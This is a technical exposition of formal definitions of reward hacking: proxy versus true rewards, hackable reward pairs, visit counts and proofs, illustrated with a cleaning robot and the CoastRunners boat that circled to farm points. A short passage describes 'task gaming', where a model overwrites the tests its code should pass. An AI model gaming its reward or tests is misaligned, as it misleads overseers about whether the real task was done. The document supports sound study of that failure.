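# Formal definitions of reward hacking and their assumption of one fixed true reward

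## Background: policies, returns, proxy rewards and true rewards

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system scores well on the measure it is trained on but does badly at what its designers wanted. The usual setting is reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and shifts towards actions that earned more. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they write down an approximation or fit one from data, and the program optimizes that instead.

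In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offered what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Papers from 2026 still use the same two concepts: a *proxy reward*, which training optimizes, and a *true reward*, by which the theorist judges the result. These accounts treat the true reward as one fixed function, but people disagree about what they want and change their minds. Which definitions and theorems still hold given such disagreement and change depends on exactly what each one uses, so this section defines the terms first.

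### Environments and policies

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Lambert (2026) illustrates these parts with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, the transition rule is the physics of the room, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

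The *environment* is a Markov decision process without its reward function. Defining it separately lets us compare how two different rewards rank the same behaviour in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this approach and also the reverse, keeping the reward fixed and varying the transition rule. Both papers assume finitely many states and actions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state, while a stochastic policy may spread the probability over several actions. A policy is stationary if its probabilities depend only on the current state. A thermostat that switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise follows a deterministic, stationary policy. If its policy also depends on how long the heater has been running, the policy is non-stationary,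 unless the running time is part of the state.

### Return and visit counts

Each run through the environment produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

is the return of that run, and the *return* of a policy, J(π), is the expected value of this sum when the policy π chooses the actions. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Returns put policies in order: one policy is better than another, under a given reward, if its return is higher.

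Nearly everything later rests on a second way of writing J(π). For a state s and an action a, the *visit count* F^π(s, a) measures how often, discounted over time, the policy takes action a in state s:

F^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the program is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 if not. Now take a single run. At step t exactly one state-action pair occurs, so the reward at that step equals the sum, over all pairs, of R(s, a) times the indicator for that pair; every term but one vanishes. Multiply by γᵗ, add up the steps and take the expectation. R(s, a) is a constant, so it moves out in front of the expectation, and the factor that it multiplies is the visit count. Hence

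J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a) = ⟨R, F^π⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action, and the angle brackets denote the ordinary dot product of two lists of numbers. Return is linear in visit counts. (A reward may also depend on the state in which the program lands. Skalse and colleagues remove that dependence by averaging over the possible next states, which leaves one number per state and action.)

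The policy and the environment determine the visit counts F^π, and the reward does not affect them, so we can use the same counts to compute the policy's return under any reward. The policy's return under the sum of two rewards is the sum of its returns under each.

Return is linear in the visit counts but generally not in the action probabilities, because changing what the program does early on also changes which states it reaches later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that return is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities, which is much harder to reason about, so theorists prefer to work with visit counts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls the visit counts the "occupancy measure" and describes their geometry. The visit counts of all stationary policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner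 of it belongs to a deterministic policy. A reward defines a direction in this space, and return grows at a constant rate in that direction. Finding a best policy then means finding a point of the polytope that lies furthest in that direction, and at least one such point is always a corner.

### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a list of three digits, each 1 if the robot cleans the corresponding room and 0 if it doesn't. Cleaning the rooms earns non-negative rewards r = [r₁, r₂, r₃], and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans.

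Let r = [1, 2, 3] be the rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, respectively. If the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, its policy is [1, 0, 1] and its return is 1 + 3 = 4. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, its return is 5. If it cleans all three rooms, its return is 6.

A stochastic policy gives each room a probability of being cleaned. If the robot tosses a fair coin for every room, its policy is [½, ½, ½] and its return is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3. If it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin for each of the other two rooms, the return is 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5.

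The robot fits the general framework if it passes through the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen once each and chooses "clean" or "skip" in each room, with no discounting and no reward for skipping. The visit count of "clean" in a room is then the probability that the robot cleans it, and J(π) = ⟨R, F^π⟩ is the sum of probability times reward from the last paragraph. The polytope is a cube whose eight corners are the deterministic policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. The stochastic policies fill the rest of the cube.

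Suppose the robot tosses a single coin in the attic and then cleans either the whole house or none of it. This policy is non-stationary because the robot has to remember the toss. Yet it cleans each room with probability one half, just like the robot with three separate coins, so it has the same visit counts and the same return of 3. The two policies would also have equal returns under any other reward of this form, because return depends only on a policy's visit counts.

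### The boat race

Most papers on reward hacking cite an example from a video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

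The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a wide circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as the target reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any score possible by completing the course in the normal way.

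The game score is the proxy reward. The circling policy has very large visit counts on the three pairs where the boat hits a target and none on the finish line. Since the score contains points only for targets, the dot product is high. The true reward would be a function that gives reward for finishing the race, but nobody had written that function down. The researchers had an informal goal and a number that seemed to track it.

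Such proxies are common in current practice. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Rogero also collects cases from 2026 in which new models cheated on such measures.

### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

Where no game score is available, developers often learn the proxy from people. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. Then they train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, to give every answer a score. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in detail, is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be

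P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Lambert counts the finished reward model as a proxy reward, because even a nearly perfect one is at best correlated with how useful the chatbot turns out to be.

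The general framework also applies to language models. In the usual set-up, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after that one step, without discounting. The visit count of a prompt and an answer is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt.

We can optimize a model's outputs for a proxy reward with or without further training. *Best-of-n sampling* requires no further training. It draws n answers from the model, scores each with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the proxy more strongly. For example, the robot that tosses a fair coin for each room could draw up n plans and keep the one with the highest reward under r = [1, 2, 3]. It would clean the whole house 12.5 percent of the time with n = 1, about 41 percent with n = 4, and about 88 percent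 with n = 16, even though it generates each plan with the same coin tosses.

*KL divergence* measures how far optimization has moved a policy from where it started. The starting point is the *base policy* (some papers say "reference policy"). If P is the distribution of outputs under the trained policy and Q the distribution under the base policy, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all outputs x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when the trained policy often produces outputs that the base policy almost never did. With the coin-tossing robot as base policy, always cleaning the kitchen and tossing for the rest lies at log 2, or about 0.69. Cleaning everything for certain lies at log 8, about 2.08. People speak loosely of a "KL distance", but the order of the two distributions matters: measured the other way round,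 both of those values are infinite, because the coin-tossing robot sometimes produces plans that the other two never do.

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the model close to the base policy. Researchers also use this divergence to measure how much optimization has occurred, for instance in experiments where a fixed scoring model, the gold reward, stands in for human judgement.

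### What "one fixed true reward" assumes

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking in the now-standard terms, as an agent doing well according to the proxy reward r̂ and poorly according to the true reward r*. A neutral name for the reward used to judge a policy is the *reference reward*. Calling it the true reward adds five assumptions.

1. The true reward exists. It may be out of reach: *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as "not directly accessible" in practice, and Karwowski and colleagues work with environments in which it is unknown. Both still write it into their formulas as a definite function.

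2. It is a single number for each state and action. The return of a policy is then a single number too, and of any two policies either one is better or they tie. Without such an order one could not speak of a hackable pair, that is, of two rewards that rank some two policies in strictly opposite order. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* goes further and subtracts the true reward from the proxy, pair by pair, which requires both numbers to be on a common scale.

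3. It is the same for every judge. The symbol R* has no index for a person. In the robot's house, everyone who lives there attaches the same three numbers to the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

4. It does not change. R*(s, a) contains no date, so the function that judges a policy after training is the one that would have judged it before. Lambert traces this to the origins of reinforcement learning, whose designers took rewards to be "stable and determinative".

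5. The policy cannot alter it. In J(π) = ⟨R*, F^π⟩ a change of policy changes the visit counts and leaves R* alone. This is compatible with reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the sensors or the memory that carry its reward signal, since Skalse and colleagues treat the corrupted signal as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. The assumption excludes a policy that changes the standard itself, such as a robot whose cleaning alters how much the people in the house care about the attic.

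## Hackable pairs: when proxy and true reward rank two policies in opposite order

A fixed true reward and a proxy each put the policies in an order, and Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing the two orders. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂, are *hackable* on a policy set Π in a given environment if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

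If Π contains no such policies, the two rewards are *unhackable*. Let R₁ be the proxy and R₂ the true reward. A step from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. (In the NeurIPS proceedings the paper has a different title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022).)

### Why the path of training does not matter

Skalse and colleagues want to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy, but they study the easier question of when optimizing it could make behaviour worse. They define optimizing as any search that produces a sequence of policies and tends to move towards higher proxy return. They make no assumptions about which policies the search passes through or whether it ever finds the best one.

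They defend this on practical grounds. Reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, its results vary a lot between runs, and better optimization can change behaviour abruptly. One of their examples is Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that learned to turn cartwheels and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator, and nobody could have listed in advance the policies that would arise during training.

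Unhackability gives a strong guarantee because the definition covers every pair of policies in Π. If the proxy return rises between any two checkpoints of a training run, the true return is not lower at the later one. Hackability is a much weaker condition, requiring only that Π contain two policies where moving from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Training may or may not make that move.

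### The cleaning robot: four cases

The policy set here consists of the robot's eight deterministic policies, or plans. Rewards are again in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

Suppose all rooms matter equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the designer forgets the kitchen and writes the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable. If one plan has a higher proxy return than another, it cleans at least one more of the two rooms the proxy covers. The other plan can make up at most 1 by cleaning the kitchen, so its true return is never higher. For example, "attic and bedroom" beats "bedroom and kitchen" by 2 to 1 under the proxy, and they tie at 2 under the true reward.

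If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0], and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2.

In the remaining two cases, the designer includes every room but gives them all the same weight. The proxy is [1, 1, 1], which counts clean rooms.

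| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True [1, 1.5, 2] | True [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], returns rise down the column, so cleaning more rooms is always better and the pair is unhackable. With [1, 1.5, 3], returns drop once, because cleaning the attic and bedroom has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but a lower true return (2.5 versus 3). The pair is hackable whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5, the combined value of the other two rooms.

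Skalse and colleagues suggest the intuition that, in such cases, we can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail we keep. This is only a rough guide. Suppose the true reward is [2, 3, 1.5] and the proxy is [2, 3, 0]. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the pair is still hackable. The bedroom alone beats the attic and kitchen together by 3 to 2 under the proxy, but loses by 3 to 3.5 under the true reward. The omitted room's value has to be compared with the gap between two plans' proxy returns, and here the kitchen's 1.5 exceeds a gap of 1. In their appendix, Skalse and colleagues concede that they have no simple rule, and that one apparently has to check that the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite order.

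### Ties, symmetry and the choice of policy set

Only strict reversals count. If one reward separates two policies and the other gives them equal returns, the two rewards can still be an unhackable pair. For example, cleaning the whole house and skipping the kitchen both have a return of 2 under the proxy [1, 1, 0], but their true returns under [1, 1, 1] are 3 and 2. A robot could therefore stop cleaning the kitchen without lowering its proxy return, even though the pair is unhackable. Unhackability only rules out losses in true return that come with a rise in proxy return, so the best policy under the proxy may still have a low true return.

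The definition is also symmetric, because exchanging π and π′ swaps the two rewards. This is odd, since the proxy and the true reward play very different roles in training. Skalse and colleagues point out that considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises would not break the symmetry, because the two policies that make a pair of rewards hackable already form such a sequence.

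Hackability depends only on how the two rewards order the policies, so multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect. Rewards are *equivalent* on Π if they put its policies in the same order, ties included. On the robot's eight plans, [1, 1.5, 2] is equivalent to [2, 3, 4], and also to [1, 1.6, 2.1], which is not a multiple of it. A reward is *trivial* on Π if every policy in Π has the same return. Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with any other reward. Neither case helps a designer much, because an equivalent proxy must reproduce the whole true order and a trivial proxy gives training nothing to optimize.

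Trivial rewards also show that unhackability is not transitive. If it were, any two rewards would be unhackable, since each is unhackable with a trivial one. The robot example shows the same thing without trivial rewards. The reward [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with [1, 1, 1], and [1, 1, 1] is unhackable with [1, 1.5, 2]. But [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1.5, 2] are hackable, because cleaning only the attic returns more than cleaning only the kitchen under the first reward (1 versus 0) and less under the second (1 versus 2). So a series of small revisions, each unhackable with the one before, can end in a reward that is hackable with the original.

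Whether a reward pair is hackable also depends on the policy set Π. Adding policies to Π can create reversals but never remove them. Suppose the robot can also follow a stochastic policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing. Its return is 0.5 under both [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1]. Cleaning only the kitchen has a return of 0 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order and the pair becomes hackable. If Π contains all stochastic policies, hardly any unhackable pairs remain.

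Very small policy sets also limit how two rewards can differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects a proxy by collecting preferences between runs of two policies, one optimized for the current proxy and one safe reference policy. On a set with just two policies, either two rewards agree on the order, they reverse it, or at least one of them is trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for any policy set whose visit counts lie on a single line. Return is linear in visit counts, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay constant.

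### Simplification

A designer usually hopes that the proxy is a simpler version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues make this precise with an asymmetric special case of unhackability. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward on Π if it meets three conditions:

- whenever the true return of π′ is higher than that of π, the proxy return of π′ is at least as high as that of π;
- whenever two policies tie under the true reward, they tie under the proxy;
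- at least two policies tie under the proxy but not under the true reward.

A simplification may assign equal returns to policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it must preserve every tie in the true reward. The reward [1, 1, 1] simplifies [1, 1.5, 2] because it combines eight distinct true returns into four groups and keeps the groups in order. The reward [1, 1, 0] does not simplify [1, 1, 1], although the two are unhackable, because the attic and the kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy.

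Giving two policies the same proxy return often forces other pairs of policies to have equal proxy returns too. Suppose cleaning the whole house has the same proxy return as cleaning everything except the attic. Then the attic's proxy reward must be 0, so adding the attic to any other plan doesn't change that plan's proxy return either. Skalse and colleagues picture this as flattening the cube of policies into a square.

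Two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable with each other, but two rewards that share a simplification can be hackable. For example, [1, 1, 1] simplifies both [1, 1.5, 2] and [2, 1.5, 1], which rank the attic and the kitchen in opposite order.

### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it is symmetric. Suppose a robot's proxy rewards only washing dishes. A policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty has a low proxy return and a very high true return. The two rewards rank this policy and ordinary dishwashing in opposite order, so they are hackable. But a robot will not stumble on a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes, so training would not move from that policy to a worse one. They do worry about *simple* policies with low proxy return and high true return. Training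 could find one early, which would lead people to trust the proxy, and then move on to a worse policy.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) take the result of Skalse and colleagues to mean that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, a condition they consider "clearly too restrictive". This reading is correct for large sets of stochastic policies but not for the robot's eight plans, where [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] without being a multiple of it.

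Laidlaw and colleagues' other complaint also applies to small policy sets. Optimizing the negative of the true reward makes things worse, but they would hardly call that reward hacking, because nobody would have thought it a reasonable proxy. The hackable-pair definition does not distinguish this from a decent proxy with one flaw. The robot's eight plans form 28 pairs. With the true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 0, 0] reverses one pair and the proxy [−1, −1, −1] reverses 22, yet both count as hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues instead judge a proxy by how well it correlates with the true reward under a base policy.

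Skalse and colleagues propose two ways to relax their definition but leave the details to future work. The approximate version ignores a reversal unless the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some ε. With ε = 0.5, the proxy [1, 1, 1] would count as unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], because the true returns in the only reversal differ by exactly 0.5. The proxy [1, 0, 0] would still be hackable when the true reward is [1, 1, 1], because there the difference is 1. But ε is an amount of return, so multiplying the true reward by ten can push a previously ignored reversal over the threshold, even though the order of the policies has not changed.

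*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar tolerance for errors in a model of the environment. Under its definition, a reversal counts only if the gap between the two policies' returns exceeds ε in both the model and the true environment. The proof adapts easily to rewards. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than c for any state and action, then a policy's proxy return and true return differ by at most c/(1 − γ). The two gaps in a reversal therefore add up to at most 2c/(1 − γ), so they cannot both exceed c/(1 − γ). This bound is 10c when γ = 0.9 and 100c when γ = 0.99. It is less useful when c is large, and Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

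The probabilistic version measures how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. This would distinguish one reversed pair from 22, and it could give the climate-solving dishwasher almost no weight. But it requires assuming how likely training is to encounter each policy, and Skalse and colleagues set out to avoid that kind of assumption.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee reward hacking, although unhackability rules it out. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxies by hand for several environments, optimized them, and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

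A hackable proxy can still lead to the best policy. With the proxy [1, 1, 1] and the true reward [1, 1.5, 3], cleaning the whole house is optimal under both, so a robot that finds this plan does as well as possible. The harmful step, from cleaning the kitchen alone to cleaning the attic and bedroom, matters only if training takes it and stops there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy *misspecified* if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the best policy available. By that definition, this hackable proxy is not misspecified, but the unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] can be, because skipping the kitchen is optimal for it and loses a third of the true return under [1, 1, 1].

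Hackability is a property of two rewards together with a policy set and an environment, so we can establish it before training. Whether a system *has hacked* its reward also depends on the trained system. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* therefore treats the exploitation of a misspecified reward as a property of a model checkpoint, the reward it was trained on, and the true reward. It distinguishes this from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a user's task, for example by overwriting the tests its code should pass. Task gaming can arise even when no flawed training reward reinforced it, so observing it in a deployed model does not show that the model hacked its training reward.

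## Why unhackable pairs almost vanish when all policies are allowed

When the robot has only its eight plans, a designer can leave out the kitchen and still have an unhackable proxy. This is no longer possible once the robot may clean each room with any probability. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result (Theorem 1) that in any environment, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that policy set are equivalent on it.

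A set of stationary policies is *open* if any slight change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set, so the theorem covers the set of all stationary policies. On that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial.

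The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, stating that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". Taken literally, this is false, because any reward is unhackable with its double. The theorem in the body of the paper also allows equivalent rewards.

Equivalent rewards can look quite different on paper. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem of Skalse and Abate that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when three kinds of change turn one into the other:

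- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- changing how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its average over next states the same;
- *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Potential shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel over a run and leave only −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the policy. Giving the robot a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic is equivalent to giving it a penalty of 1 for skipping the attic. None of these changes allows a designer to leave out something that matters.

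### Probabilities reveal exchange rates

The proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1] became hackable once the robot could clean the attic with probability one half. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to that policy raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

Deterministic plans avoid this because they can gain proxy return only in whole rooms. A plan that randomizes can gain half a room or a hundredth of a room on average and still lose the whole kitchen.

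Ranking stochastic policies requires the exact ratios between the rooms' values, while ranking the eight plans requires only a rough idea of those values. The rewards [1, 1.5, 2] and [1, 1.6, 2.1], for example, rank the eight plans identically. But they disagree about whether cleaning the kitchen 76 percent of the time is better than always cleaning the bedroom. The kitchen policy has the higher value under the first reward (1.52 against 1.5) and the lower value under the second (1.596 against 1.6). The two rewards are therefore equivalent on the eight plans but hackable on the stochastic policies. Expected utility theory in economics rests on the same fact, that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to its scale and zero point.

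### Proof by mixing the best and the worst policy

The proof is short if the policy set contains all non-stationary policies. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial.

If R₁ and R₂ are an unhackable pair, some policy π\* is best under both. To see why, take a best policy for each reward. If each policy did strictly better than the other under its own reward, the pair would be hackable. So the two policies tie under at least one reward, and the policy chosen for the other reward is best under both. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ is worst under both.

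Now let π_λ be the policy that tosses a biased coin at the start of a run, then follows π\* throughout with probability λ and π⊥ throughout with probability 1 − λ. Its return under either reward is the weighted average

J(π_λ) = λ J(π\*) + (1 − λ) J(π⊥).

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily from the worst to the best. Any policy π therefore has the same return as exactly one mixture under R₁, with λ = α, and exactly one under R₂, with λ = β.

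If α is smaller than β, the mixture halfway between α and β has a higher return than π under R₁ and a lower return than π under R₂. If α is larger, the reverse holds. Either way the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. So α = β for every policy, and both returns rank policies by this one number, which makes the rewards equivalent.

With the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], cleaning everything is best under both and cleaning nothing is worst under both. Let π_λ be the policy that cleans everything with probability λ and nothing otherwise, so its proxy return is 2λ and its true return is 3λ. Cleaning only the kitchen has the same proxy return as π_λ at λ = 0 and the same true return at λ = 1/3. Halfway between these values, at λ = 1/6, π_λ has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (1/3 versus 0) but a lower true return (1/2 versus 1).

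The mixture is non-stationary, and averaging the action probabilities instead gives a different policy. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction once and sticking to it, whereas averaging the probabilities means choosing again at every step.

This difficulty is avoidable because Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same visit counts. The counterpart takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's visit count divided by the total visits to the state. For example, if an agent waits once and then stops, with γ = 0.9, its visit counts are 1 for waiting and 0.9 for stopping. Its counterpart therefore waits with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53, at every step. The counterpart's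 runs vary in length, but it has the same visit counts and so the same return under every reward.

Replacing each mixture with its stationary counterpart proves the theorem for the set of all stationary policies. This argument can fail for a smaller set, because the counterpart may lie outside it.

### Proof by geometry

Skalse and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 covers these smaller sets too. It rests on visit counts.

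Visit counts have |S|·|A| entries, one for each pair of state and action. The flow into a state determines the total visits to it, which gives one constraint per state and leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The robot has six visit counts, for cleaning and skipping in each of three rooms. The two counts in each room must add up to 1, which leaves the three dimensions of the cube.

Stationary policies also have |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities. Different policies in an open set have different visit counts, because the division used by Laroche and colleagues recovers a policy from its counts. Visit counts also change continuously with the policy. The visit counts of an open set of policies therefore form an open region, by the topological theorem of invariance of domain. Each point in this region has a small ball around it, and every point in the ball gives the visit counts of some available policy.

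Inside the ball, we can take a small step in any direction v, and the return changes by ⟨R, v⟩. Let r₁ and r₂ be the parts of the two reward vectors that lie along the region, since the other parts have no effect on how policies compare. Neither r₁ nor r₂ is zero, because neither reward is trivial. Let θ be the angle between them, and take the step

v = r₁/|r₁| − r₂/|r₂|.

Then the two returns change by

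⟨r₁, v⟩ = |r₁|(1 − cos θ) and ⟨r₂, v⟩ = −|r₂|(1 − cos θ).

Unless θ is zero, a step along v raises one return and lowers the other. A small enough step stays inside the ball, so the pair is hackable.

An unhackable pair must therefore have θ = 0, which means r₂ = c·r₁ for some positive number c. For any two policies, including those outside the ball, the difference in J₂ is then c times the difference in J₁, so the rewards are equivalent on the whole set.

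The angle between the robot's proxy reward, [1, 1, 0], and its true reward, [1, 1, 1], is about 35 degrees. Suppose the robot moves from the policy [½, ½, ½] to [0.6, 0.5, 0.3], cleaning the attic a little more often and the kitchen a little less. The proxy return rises from 1 to 1.1, and the true return falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

The factor 1 − cos θ also shows how weak the conclusion can be. With the true reward [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 1.001] is hackable, but any step that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by less than 0.001, if at all. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability but not the one about safety, because a reversal may lower the true return only slightly and training may never reach it. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions.

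### Near-optimal and near-deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues show that two plausible restrictions on the set of policies still leave almost no unhackable pairs. The first ignores reversals among policies with low proxy return, since a capable learner won't end up with a terrible policy. The second considers only policies that almost always take the same action in a given state, since many trained systems behave that way.

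Theorem 1 applies to the set of policies whose return is within ε of the best, for any ε > 0, because this set contains an open set. An optimal policy can be changed to take every other action with a probability so small that its return drops by less than ε. All policies close enough to the changed one also have returns within ε of the best. By a similar argument, the theorem applies to the set of policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

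For the robot, these restrictions leave room for large losses. The proxy is again [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1].

| Policy set | Change of policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| all stochastic policies | [0, 0, 1] to [0.5, 0, 0] | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 0.5 |
| proxy return within 0.1 of the best | [0.95, 0.95, 1] to [1, 1, 0] | 1.9 to 2 | 2.9 to 2 |
| some action has probability at least 0.99 in every room | [0.99, 0.99, 1] to [1, 1, 0] | 1.98 to 2 | 2.98 to 2 |

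Among the eight plans, skipping just the kitchen has the same proxy return as cleaning every room. But if the robot cleans the kitchen and misses the attic and the bedroom one time in a hundred, its proxy return is lower than if it skips the kitchen and always cleans the other two rooms.

The theorem also applies when the policy must stay close to a base policy. If the base policy gives every action positive probability, any positive limit on KL divergence allows all policies close enough to the base policy, and these contain an open set. A tight limit reduces the possible losses but doesn't remove the reversals.

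### A proof with gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) generalizes Theorem 1. Its main result compares two transition rules under one reward. The same policy has different visit counts under each rule, so the two returns are no longer linear functions on one shared space, and the step v above can't be used. The paper instead works directly with action probabilities and looks at the *gradient* of each return, the direction in which it rises fastest.

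At any policy in an open set, there are three possibilities when both gradients are nonzero:

- If the gradients lie along different lines, some direction raises one return and lowers the other.
- If they point in exactly opposite directions, following either one does the same.
- If they point in the same direction, no small step separates the two returns to first order.

So the returns avoid a reversal only if their gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero. The paper then proves that the two returns must rank all policies identically. Because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, gradients that align on a small open set also align at every policy that gives all actions positive probability. One return is then a strictly increasing, but not necessarily linear, function of the other.

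This gives Theorem 1 again when applied to two rewards in one environment. It also shows that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition rules ranks some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof doesn't require linearity in the quantity that varies, but it does rely on each return being linear in its own visit counts. Because of this, policies that tie under one return can be connected by a path along which that return stays constant. The proof uses this path to show that they also tie under the other return.

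The gradient argument also applies to neural networks. A network with fewer adjustable parameters than there are free action probabilities can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of policies. This subset contains no open set, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly. But we can instead take the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the parameters. Wherever both gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, some small update raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

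On a thin infinite set of policies, a pair may be hackable or unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each. Suppose the robot may either clean the whole house for certain or clean only the kitchen with any probability. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], all the kitchen policies tie at 0 and the whole house gets 2, so the pair is unhackable. If the robot may also clean the whole house with any probability, the one-in-six mixture from above becomes available, and the pair is hackable.

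### Finite policy sets

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues is more encouraging. They state that, on any finite policy set with at least two different visit counts, every reward R₁ has a non-trivial reward R₂ that is unhackable with it and not equivalent to it.

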